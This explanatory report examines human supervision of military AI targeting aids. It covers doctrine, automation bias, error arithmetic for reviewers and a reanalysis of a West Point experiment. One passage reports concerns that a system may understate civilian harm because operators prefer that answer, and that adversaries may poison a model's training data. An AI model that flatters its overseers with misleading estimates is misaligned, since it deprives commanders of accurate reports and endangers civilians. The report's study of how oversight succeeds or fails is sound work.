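# Human Supervision of Military AI Decision Aids, and How Armed Forces Respond When They Fail

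## How military decision aids work and where people supervise them

A military decision aid, also called a decision-support system, is software that gives a soldier, analyst or commander information, a classification or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Some aids sort intercepted messages or pick out vehicles in satellite images, and others propose targets for attack. US forces use Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine intelligence and prepare targets. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, the policy researchers Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite reports that Maven uses Anthropic's language model Claude, and point to growing use of decision aids in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran.

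Usually a person must approve what the software proposes. Does that approval lower the risk of a wrong strike or an unintended escalation, compared with more automated operation? And when a system fails early and in public, do armed forces slow down, narrow its use, redesign it or continue as before? The questions are linked because human supervision is the usual safeguard against failure, and the usual responses to a failure are more human control or better machines. If human approval catches few errors, adding another approval after an accident does little to prevent the next one.

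### From a database record to a strike

The Department of Defense's joint targeting doctrine (2018) sets out the steps leading to a strike on a target such as a munitions store on an enemy airfield. Newer editions followed in 2024 and 2026, but according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, only the 2018 text is public. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give a hypothetical example of what software could contribute to these steps, which does not describe Maven or any other fielded system.

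The store starts as a record in an intelligence database. Under the Joint Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), this was the Modernized Integrated Database, and only accounts with the code of a "responsible producer" could create, update or delete records in its controlled part. Other analysts could propose changes for that producer to review. An organization is therefore responsible for each such record, though the record's accuracy depends on the most recent check of the site. Software can combine sources at this stage, as it does in the hypothetical case with intercepted communications, satellite images and social media posts by nearby civilians. NDTV reports that some targeting experts also hope for automated checks against public maps, so that a human reviews any mismatch.

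Analysts then open an electronic target folder, which collects the intelligence, planning and legal material on the store. They work out what the store does for the enemy, how soon its loss would have an effect and how quickly the enemy could replace it. Once the folder meets the command's standards, the store goes on a list of candidate targets. Software can detect objects in the images, draft parts of the folder and rank the candidates. In the hypothetical case, analysts receive a ranked list with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that such ranking and filtering can turn a decision-maker into a supervisor, who keeps the formal authority but chooses among options the machine has already narrowed. An analyst who works down from the top of the list may never reach a lower-ranked entry that needed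 closer review.

The next step is vetting, in which intelligence agencies check the evidence about what the target is and what it does. The Department of Defense made this step optional, intending it for targets that the commander considers at high risk of mischaracterization or that may also serve civilians, because vetting every target would strain the agencies and draw analysts away from the riskiest cases. The agencies' findings do not bind the commander. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want something close to the opposite, a careful human review of each AI-generated target at each stage. Under the department's approach, a store that looks routine can skip an outside check on whether it is still a store. Reviewing every target would require analysts, whose number does not rise because software proposes more targets.

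A validation board then considers whether the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when military units may use force). Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, military lawyers interpret the law and the rules. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. Software can compare the store's coordinates with that list almost instantly, but it will miss a school that nobody has added to the list.

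Specialists choose an aimpoint and a weapon for the store, and estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby. Much of this work relied on calculation long before the current wave of AI. Established models predict a weapon's effect from its angle of fall and the target's size, shape and hardness. Newer software could draft whole strike options. In the hypothetical case, the target prepares to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in position. The system proposes a munition with a larger blast radius and gives a new estimate of civilian harm. The officer, the commander and a lawyer then weigh the chance of losing the target against the added danger to civilians. US doctrine does not let them decide from the numbers alone, and strikes with expected harm above a set threshold go to the Secretary of Defense or the President for a decision.

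The commander then approves, changes or rejects a prioritized list that includes the store as one entry, normally after hearing a summary of the plan. Units receive their orders, plan the mission and carry out the strike. "A person approved it" can therefore refer to an analyst who spent days on the folder or to a commander who heard a briefing about the list.

The Air Force separates deliberate targeting, in which planners can put a target into a scheduled plan, from dynamic targeting, which handles targets that turn up too late for one. Either process can apply to a fixed building, but under dynamic targeting people have much less time to make the same judgments.

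### In, on and out of the loop

A system with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a supervisor stops it. A system with a human out of the loop acts without further intervention. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to the Pentagon's categories of weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon has a human in the loop because it engages only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself, with a human on the loop who watches and can halt it. A fully autonomous weapon selects and engages targets with the human out of the loop.

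The phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe single steps better than whole systems. A targeting platform might discard thousands of images a day as uninteresting without anyone checking them, so the human is out of the loop at that step. The same platform might update a vehicle's position on a shared map as reports arrive, with a watch officer on the loop who can overrule it. It might also draft a strike option that cannot proceed until a commander signs it, which puts the commander in the loop. An official who says this platform has a human in the loop is describing only the strike option.

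Officials use "human in the loop" in more than one sense. The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026, and that Bloomberg reviewed, describes current practice as human in the loop because "a human initiates actions", and envisions a move to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That wording is about who starts an action, whereas the ordinary definition is about who approves it. If software proposes a target nobody had asked about and then waits for a person's approval, a human is in the loop by the ordinary definition but arguably not by the doctrine's. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

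### Trusting a machine too much or too little

How a person treats the machine's advice matters more than whether a person is present at a step. Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission), as Patriot missile crews did in 2003 when they fired on allied aircraft that their system had labelled as missiles. It can also lead people to miss what the machine did not flag (an error of omission). If no alert sounds, for example, an operator may overlook a drone that is visible on the raw radar picture.

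Algorithm aversion is the reverse, rejecting a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than the alternative. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives an example from aircraft carriers. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 jet, the flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck, and manual correction makes a crash more likely. The Navy's flight manual therefore tells pilots to keep out of the loop and watch closely. A pilot who grabbed the stick out of distrust of the computer would be showing algorithm aversion. Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that putting a human in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. The example shows that a hands-off rule can be safer for a narrow, thoroughly understood task, but it does not show that targeting is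 such a task.

Calibrated trust lies between the two errors and means that a person's reliance on a system rises and falls with its actual accuracy. An image analyst with calibrated trust might accept the software's tank detections in open desert but recheck each one in forest, where tests had found more mistakes. An officer who accepts 95 percent of a system's proposals may be biased or may be right, and researchers cannot tell which without knowing how often the system is correct under those conditions.

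### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It sets this standard without referring to a human "in the loop". It also calls for realistic testing, trained operators and controls they can readily understand. Most fully autonomous weapons, unlike semi-autonomous ones, need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

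"Appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper in which the right level of judgment varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within one weapon. Human judgment here covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and it does not require manual control at the moment of firing. The directive's text permits weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets on their own, so Annett and Giordano overstate it when they write that it mandates human involvement in every engagement.

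A decision aid can fall outside these rules altogether. The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which can include a platform that only sends a list of targets to a headquarters. But the directive's glossary counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it uses autonomy to identify potential targets, cue them to an operator or rank selected ones. The directive therefore covers target-recognition software inside a missile battery, but may not cover much the same software on a headquarters server. If it doesn't, the law of war and the department's general principles for AI still apply to that software, but the directive's requirements for testing and operator training do not.

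Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute the omission to a presumption that decision aids preserve human judgment because they only shape the use of force. They want the directive to cover these aids, with one named person accountable for each engagement in which AI helped generate the target. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, goes further, proposing to treat the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would close the gap, but the Pentagon would then have to decide when an intelligence database becomes part of a weapon.

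The directive is due for revision and may be overdue. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, President Trump gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days, until September 3, to update it and ordered a review every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in late July. In October, an analyst quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) still gave "appropriate levels of human judgment" as the department's term. No public report of a new version had appeared by early December, so the January 2023 text is the latest known version. The Pentagon could have issued a new one without announcing it. The law requires the Secretary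 to notify the congressional defense committees of any change within 30 days, and the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without telling the public.

### Adoption and failure

Measuring how armed forces respond to failure requires tracking both the pace and the scope of adoption. Pace is how fast a system spreads through a force, and scope is how many tasks and how much authority the force gives it. One can increase while the other decreases. After an accident, an army might install a system in twice as many headquarters but forbid it to propose targets. A count of installations would miss that restriction.

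Most published numbers concern the pace of adoption. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, and puts the number of AI projects under way in the Pentagon at more than 300. The auditors surveyed officials from ten of the projects, which include tools for identifying targets and improving tactical decisions. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Military Times adds that the division responsible for guidance on responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February. None of these numbers measures how much authority any one system has.

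The directive's definition of "failure" includes malfunctions, coding errors, jamming, decoys, human error and faulty interaction between people and machines. For decision aids, it helps to separate three cases. The software can make a mistake, as when it labels a bus as a missile launcher although the image is clear. Its data can be wrong, as when it correctly reports a database entry for a building that changed hands years ago. Or people can misuse a system that works, as the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* did in 1988 when they shot down an airliner that their own equipment correctly showed to be climbing. The directive's examples of causes do not include outdated records, but the list is open-ended.

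Real accidents often combine the three, and an enemy can provoke any of them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe adversaries who corrupt a model's training data or feed it false sensor readings, and systems that understate civilian harm because operators prefer to hear that. Researchers have seen such technical faults in experiments with advanced models, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways say it is plausible, not established, that they occur in military operations. Telling the three apart matters most when choosing a remedy, because retraining a model does not correct an outdated database, and a second reviewer who consults the same database will approve the same wrong building.

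## Why a human check can lower or raise the risk of error

Suppose that software proposes N targets and that a share e of them is wrong, for example because a building no longer stores weapons. A reviewer catches a share d of the wrong ones. The number of wrong targets that pass is then

N × e × (1 − d)

Adding a reviewer is meant to raise d. Installing new software usually changes all three quantities at once. The table uses invented numbers to show a headquarters before and after it installs faster, more accurate software.

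| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Targets proposed (N) | 50 | 1,000 |
| Share of proposals that are wrong (e) | 10% | 5% |
| Share of wrong proposals caught (d) | 80% | 40% |
| Wrong targets caught | 4 | 20 |
| Wrong targets approved | 1 | 30 |
| Wrong share of all approved targets | about 2% | about 3% |

The new software has half the error rate, yet 30 times as many wrong targets pass review, because the list is 20 times as long and the reviewer misses 60 percent of the errors instead of 20 percent. Each approved target is also slightly less likely to be correct than before. The headquarters might not notice, because its reviewer now catches 20 errors instead of 4, which looks like an improvement. Naito (2026) uses the same formula in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on human review of AI output, and points out that institutions respond only to the errors they detect.

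Reviewers also reject correct targets. If they reject 10 percent of the correct targets on the 1,000-target list, they lose 95 of them to stop 20 wrong strikes. Leaving aside the reviewers' time, that is worthwhile if a wrong strike is at least 4.75 times as bad as missing a correct target. The ratio is probably far higher for a strike on an apartment building, but it may be lower for a missile battery under attack, because failing to fire at a real missile can kill as many people as firing at a friendly aircraft. Review lowers the share of approved targets that are wrong only if reviewers reject wrong targets at a higher rate than correct ones. Rejecting half the list at random would halve the number of wrong strikes but leave that share unchanged.

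### What determines how many errors a reviewer catches

The most obvious factor is how much time reviewers have for each target. If the reviewers in the example have 100 hours, they can spend two hours on each of 50 targets but only six minutes on each of 1,000. Naito cites research finding that patent examiners with fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid on average. Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if the workload keeps growing. Naito calculates that if it grows 30 percent a year, doubling review capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years. But Naito's argument concerns institutions that outsiders can flood with submissions, such as patent offices, whereas an army runs its own targeting software and can limit how many targets it lists.

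A short check can still be useful. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which an AI reviewer checking another AI's drafts caught 32 percent of the defective ones with one lookup, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine. The arithmetic applies more widely, although the test did not directly concern people. At the test's figures of 3 minutes per lookup and 10 hours per missed error, a full check of nine lookups saved time only when the error rate exceeded 4.5 percent. If a missed error were equivalent to 1,000 hours of work, the threshold would drop to 0.045 percent. Better software is therefore a weak reason to stop checking targets, because a missed error there can kill people.

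But better software makes errors rarer, and people tend to miss rare things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a visual search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7 percent of targets when targets appeared half the time, and 30 percent when they appeared 1 percent of the time. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were more inclined to answer that nothing was there, although they could still distinguish targets from their surroundings about as well. Expertise made no significant difference. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the pooled estimate may be too high.

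For a target reviewer, such a shift would mean approving more wrong targets and rejecting fewer correct ones. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for this shift, including pairs of searchers and forced delays. Only one worked, which was to insert periods in which the objects were common and participants received feedback, but it also produced more false alarms. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to drifting attention. If they are right, shorter work periods might help more than warnings to be suspicious.

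Target reviewers read documents as well as images, and they seldom learn after each decision whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when participants received feedback after every trial, so the effect may be smaller in targeting than in the laboratory.

### Independence

Time and attention help little if the reviewer relies on the same evidence as the machine. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 900 of 1,000 proposed targets come from fresh records and 100 from stale ones. The machine is wrong about 10 of the fresh cases and 40 of the stale ones, or 5 percent overall. The reviewer reads the same records and catches 90 percent of the errors in the fresh cases, but only 10 percent in the stale ones, because an outdated record can look correct. The reviewer therefore misses 1 wrong target from the fresh records and 36 from the stale ones.

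An ordinary test would make this reviewer seem much better at catching the machine's errors than they are. If examiners planted errors evenly across all 1,000 folders, the reviewer would miss 18 percent of them. At that rate, the reviewer would wrongly approve 9 of the machine's 50 errors, but the true number is 37.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an analysis of AI in software security, gives a general formula for the rate at which errors escape. It equals the machine's average error rate times the reviewer's average miss rate, plus the covariance of the two, which is large when both tend to fail on the same cases. In the stale-record example, the product is 0.9 percent and the covariance adds 2.8 percentage points. Ghanem proposes dividing the actual escape rate by the rate that independent failures would produce. A result of 1 indicates independence, and in this example it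 is about 4.

A second reviewer with the same records and habits would catch four or five of the 37 remaining errors, while one who used recent images and caught 80 percent of errors would stop about 30. Extra reviewers can even do harm if each assumes that the others have looked carefully. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* raises a similar concern about nuclear facilities, where adding guards may reduce security.

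The same staff could also catch more errors by checking fewer folders more carefully. In the example, the original reviewer opens all 1,000 folders and catches 13 errors. If that reviewer instead compared only 50 of the stale folders with recent images and caught 80 percent of the errors in them, the total would be 16. This supports the Pentagon's policy of reserving vetting for riskier targets, if someone can tell which records are stale.

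Some forces require evidence beyond the machine's output. According to an article in the legal journal JUSTICE, Israeli commanders evaluating a target must consider the underlying sensor data, the timestamps of images and intercepted communications. A timestamp could reveal that a record is out of date if the commander had time to look at it. In Afghanistan, the NATO-led force began in 2009 to pay more attention to what normal civilian activity looked like around a possible target. CNA (2018), a US research organization, found that this and related changes seemed to reduce civilian casualties without apparent harm to the mission. The force changed several procedures together, so the effect of these observations cannot be isolated from the data.

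Reviewers can also lose their independence if they see the machine's answer first. Ghanem recommends that they record their own judgment before seeing it, but presents the benefit as a hypothesis with indirect support. This is difficult in targeting, where the software's proposal is often the reason for opening the target folder. A headquarters could still hide the confidence score at first and mix in some sites that the software had not proposed.

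### Cheap prediction and human judgment

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) argue that AI makes people more important in war. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in an image is a launcher. Judgment means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth, including how much danger to civilians a strike could justify. They expect good data and human judgment to become more valuable as AI makes prediction easier, just as people buy more butter when bread becomes cheaper.

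They recommend automation where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics. They want people to work with machines on intelligence and planning, where data are plentiful but judgments are difficult. Targeting is their example of a task with clear goals but sparse data, where a machine may follow a precise instruction using bad information and hit civilians or friendly forces.

The error model supports much of this. Sparse data raise e, and they also lower d if the reviewer depends on them too. Goldfarb and Lindsay add that an intelligent enemy will change tactics or corrupt the data, so an error rate measured in peacetime may not hold in war. But armed forces will not necessarily add more human judgment even if it becomes more valuable. A headquarters can accept 1,000 AI predictions and keep the same few lawyers and analysts. The distinction between prediction and judgment is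 also less clear than it was in 2020, because a language model can now draft a strike option that already trades speed against danger to civilians.

### Accidents in complex systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents gives a reason to doubt any added safeguard. Perrow argued that systems with many interacting parts and little slack between them will have accidents because of their structure, even when the staff are competent. A new check is one more part that can interact with the others in unexpected ways. Paul Scharre's report for the Washington think tank CNAS, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, applies the theory to autonomous weapons.

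The theory exposes a weakness in the error model, which is based on one target at a time. Defense One (2015) describes an autonomous weapon that works perfectly 99.99 percent of the time and fails very badly the rest. Over a million engagements, that rate could mean 100 isolated mistakes, or 100 in one afternoon before anyone turned the system off. The second pattern would be much more likely to start a war. The article compares the danger to the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading algorithms interacted and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent within minutes.

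Researchers who study high-reliability organizations are more optimistic. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), they cite the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and submarines, which have excellent safety records despite complex technology. They attribute these records to a culture that defers to expertise and learns from failures, and to authority that can move up or down the hierarchy as the situation requires. *Machine Failing* finds both theories too narrow for software-intensive systems, where flaws can also arise during procurement and development.

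If these researchers are right, an organization can raise d by training reviewers and giving them real authority to refuse. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis air defense system and concludes that organizations can use the same technology in very different ways. It also finds that efforts to reduce automation bias can succeed, but that mishaps remain possible, especially under stress. The record of US nuclear forces is similarly mixed. Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan's judgment, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), that these forces had been less safe during the Cold War than people knew, but safer than anyone should have expected.

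For a planned strike on a fixed building, the two theories conflict less than they seem to, because people often have days to notice a mistake and a human check can add to that time. Air defense crews may have seconds, which is closer to the conditions Perrow described. The carrier comparison is also limited, because a deck crew sees at once when a landing goes wrong, while a target reviewer may never learn that a building was a school.

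### More lawful strikes

A force could cause far more destruction than before even if it approved no wrong targets. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) presents an argument he developed with another legal scholar, Yuval Shany. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. Armies often hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they cannot find and attack every target. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that identifies 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. The software removes one of the practical limits, so the amount of force used can rise toward the legal maximum.

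In the error model, e is then zero, so no wrong targets pass, however long the list is. But lawful strikes can also kill civilians. If they killed one civilian in every ten attacks (another invented figure), 100 attacks would kill 10 civilians and 5,000 would kill 500. A lawyer who checked each strike separately would have no legal reason to stop any of them.

In *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force*, Shany and Shereshevsky nevertheless see a benefit in human approval, because the user of a decision aid can still choose to spare a lawful target. An autonomous weapon programmed to attack every lawful target would turn permission to attack into an instruction. For this reason, *Programmed to Obey* (2025) opposes such weapons even if they follow the rules of war better than people do. The two scholars accept, however, that a large enough reduction in suffering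 could outweigh this objection.

One proposal for restoring restraint is to presume that a strike proposed by a decision aid is illegal if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Another is to allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky warns that stricter rules could encourage defenders to place more of their forces among civilians. He also describes the argument as theoretical and leaves open whether armies in bitter urban wars would destroy much less without the software. That depends partly on what limited the number of strikes before the software was introduced. If a force has more targets than bombs, a longer target list may let it choose targets that endanger fewer civilians.

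### When full automation would be safer

People make serious mistakes in war even without AI. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that soldiers may use excessive force out of fear, revenge or hatred, and exhaustion makes careful work harder. The JUSTICE article suggests that AI could help commanders consider more information quickly and comply with the law, at least until data show otherwise. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* argues that common fears about military AI involve little risk of civilian casualties or fratricide, partly because armed forces use weapons within a larger process of control. How reassuring this is depends on how well that process works. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cautions that automation may reduce human error but add new kinds of mistake. A faulty model can repeat the same mistake in every headquarters that uses it, while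 tired analysts are less likely to all make the same one.

A machine that makes fewer errors than a tired person may not make fewer than the same machine with a person checking it. A reviewer who can only reject proposals cannot increase the number of wrong strikes as long as N and e stay the same. If the reviewer catches nothing, N × e wrong targets pass, as they would without a reviewer. Full automation is therefore safer only if adding the human check raises N or e.

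A human check may make everyone else less careful. Scharre told Breaking Defense that an inattentive supervisor provides only "the illusion of human judgment". Suppose a force without reviewers allowed its system to attack only the 200 clearest targets, and 2 percent of them were wrong. The force would make four wrong strikes. If it accepted 1,000 targets because it had a reviewer, 5 percent were wrong, and the reviewer caught a tenth of the errors, it would make 45 wrong strikes.

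A person who can change the machine's answer may also introduce errors, as a pilot could by taking the controls during a carrier launch. If a machine is right in 990 of 1,000 cases, and its operator corrects 5 of the 10 errors but makes 3 percent of the correct answers wrong, errors rise from 10 to about 35. In air defense, waiting for approval can itself be fatal, and a fully automatic system might save more lives even if it made more identification errors.

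Ghanem lists conditions that favor more autonomy in software security, including actions that people can reverse, an independent way to verify the result, decisions too fast for competent review, and a volume of decisions that would turn review into rubber-stamping. Intercepting a missile can meet the condition about speed, and striking the targets on a long list can meet the one about volume. But neither action is reversible, and Ghanem considers reversibility the most important criterion. A force can also shorten a target list that is too long to review.

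To find out which arrangement is safer, a force could take old cases in which investigators have established the truth and give them to the machine alone, to people alone and to people who see the machine's proposal. It could then compare both wrong approvals and wrong rejections. In live operations, the force could plant errors in the queue, record how long reviewers take and compare how often they overrule the machine with how often it is wrong. The planted errors would have to resemble the machine's own, including those caused by outdated records. Investigators would also need to examine random samples of approved and rejected targets, because complaints and news reports reveal only some mistakes. The force would also have to record whether commanders accept longer lists or weaker evidence when they know that a person will check the targets.

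## Experiments on how far soldiers follow machine advice

Experimenters decide in advance when the machine will be wrong, so they can measure directly whether people reject its wrong advice more often than its correct advice. Few such experiments have involved military personnel, and most of those used cadets.

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka were already studying automation bias in the 1990s, before current AI. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who concluded that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A likely explanation is that people check a very accurate aid less because checking almost never turns up a mistake. An experiment with a poor aid can therefore make people look more careful than they would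 be with a good one.

### Knowing a little about AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which appeared in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024, reports a survey experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers expected a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

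The results followed that pattern. People with the least AI background were slightly averse to the algorithm, while those with somewhat more relied on it too much. Over-reliance leveled off among people with the most background. Answers also depended on the difficulty of the task, the person's general trust in AI, and how competent the adviser was said to be.

This does not show that teaching soldiers about AI would move them along the curve. The researchers compared people who already differed, and those who know more about AI probably differ in other ways too. Their measure of "background" was also based mostly on exposure and experience, such as following AI news, writing programs or using a translation app. Two quiz questions about AI made up a fifth of the measure, because only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered them correctly. People at the top of the curve have therefore had a lot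 of contact with AI, but few of them showed that they understood it. If the curve does reflect cause and effect, a one-hour briefing could make a wary soldier rely too much on AI.

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed the public partly because they saw no reason to think the junior personnel who identify aircraft would do the task differently. Three years later, they and Samotin tested future officers on the same task.

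### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point completed the aircraft experiment. Participants used a guide to wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape to identify an aircraft as their own side's or an adversary's. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 public survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

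Every participant began with five practice rounds, which had no time limit and gave immediate feedback. Ten real rounds followed, each with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft obscured. In the first five of these, they could still see enough to work out the correct answer. In the last five, one of the three features was completely hidden, so they could not always verify the advice.

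The experiment had nine conditions. In eight of them, participants gave a first answer, received advice, and then gave a final answer. These eight varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it, and whether the advice was right or wrong. In the ninth, participants learned that their team could not reach them, and they had no chance to revise their first answer.

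In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for civilians. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice 44.4 percent of the time and civilians 45.1 percent. In a statistical model restricted to rounds with wrong AI advice, cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent. The model adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and AI background. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for civilians, do not overlap.

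The researchers conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than civilians and that both groups were far more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. The counts support the first conclusion much better than the second.

The paper describes an analysis of rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the researchers appear to have also counted rounds in which the two agreed. The 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in total, and received AI advice in about 44 percent of them. That is about 519 rounds, close to the 516 the paper reports. The civilian total of 1,592 also matches the number of easier rounds with AI advice. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of these rounds.

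The table shows the effect of dividing by the number of rounds in which each outcome was possible, assuming that exactly half the advice was correct.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all rounds, as published | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of rounds with wrong advice | about 8% | about 18% |
| "Rejected" correct advice | 229 | 718 |
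| Share of all rounds, as published | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Share of rounds with correct advice | about 89% | about 90% |

The recalculated rates for wrong advice almost match those from the statistical model, so 8 and 18 percent are better estimates than 3.9 and 9.0 percent. The recalculated rates for correct advice are implausibly high, because they would mean that people who were willing to change their minds at all turned down nine out of ten correct suggestions.

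The likely reason is that the researchers seem to have recorded a rejection whenever a cadet did not switch answers, even if the cadet had correctly identified a friendly aircraft and the AI agreed. Cadets were right in 77 percent of practice rounds. At that rate, about 199 of the 258 rounds with correct advice would have begun with the right answer, leaving about 59 in which a cadet could reject the advice. Cadets switched to the correct answer in about 29 of those and kept a wrong one in about 30. The real rejection rate would then be about half, based on far fewer cases. The paper's appendix does not separate rounds in which the advice matched the first answer, so the exact rate is unknown.

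The same correction makes the cadets look better. Wrong advice would have contradicted a correct first answer in about 199 rounds, and cadets followed it in 20 of them, or 10 percent. They accepted about half of the correct advice that contradicted them. They therefore seem to have looked at the aircraft again and used what they saw to decide which advice to accept. These figures are rough, because the number of rounds with correct advice could have been about ten higher or lower by chance. Still, the two rates would be equal only if the cadets had done no better than guessing in the easier rounds.

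The civilians are harder to assess. They were right in only 52 percent of practice rounds. At that rate, they would have accepted about 35 percent of the wrong advice that contradicted them, but only 20 percent of the correct advice that did. People are unlikely to prefer wrong advice, so the civilians probably did better in the easier rounds than in practice. If their first answers were right 65 percent of the time, they followed right and wrong advice equally often, about 28 percent of the time.

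"Aversion" is also a questionable name for what the cadets did, because the machine was less reliable than they were. The AI chose correctly between two answers half the time, which is no better than chance, while the cadets were right about three quarters of the time in practice. Ignoring the AI would have been a good strategy, although they had no way to know that. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that a person may keep an answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the machine.

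### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped the cadets, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets scored 0.41 and the civilians 0.25 on the index of AI background, which runs from 0 to 1. The cadets were also more skeptical of AI in a useful way. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, while far more civilians agreed than disagreed. Cadets were less likely than civilians to call AI sinister and more likely to call it dangerous.

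But in the statistical model, neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted who followed wrong advice. This result doesn't support a role for knowledge of AI, but it doesn't rule one out either, because a simple model could miss a curve that rises and then levels off.

Skill at the task might also explain the gap. It makes sense for someone who is close to guessing to follow an adviser with a good test record, even if the adviser is sometimes wrong. The gap remained after the model adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only crudely.

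The two groups also answered three years apart. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and made millions of people familiar with confident but false answers from AI. The researchers argue that the aircraft task does not depend on technological knowledge and that the average person is still near the beginning of the learning curve. That argument is reasonable for the task, but much less so for attitudes toward a machine's advice. The cadets were also volunteers (236 of the 529 invited took part, for a little course credit), and 72 percent were men, compared with 43 percent of the civilians. Testing new and graduating cadets in the same year would separate the effect of a West Point education from most of these differences.

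The adviser's testing status affected cadets more than civilians. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 percent when testing was still under way. For civilians, the rates were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. The contrast between the groups is clear, but the levels are uncertain because the overall switching rates in the paper's tables are about twice as high as those in its text.

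Kahn and colleagues treat this as evidence of calibrated trust. It shows that cadets pay attention to what they hear about testing, which is a good habit if the information is true. In the experiment the information was useless, because the "tested" adviser was right no more often than the other. A force that tested its software in open desert and then used it in a forest could mislead these cadets more easily than it could mislead the civilians.

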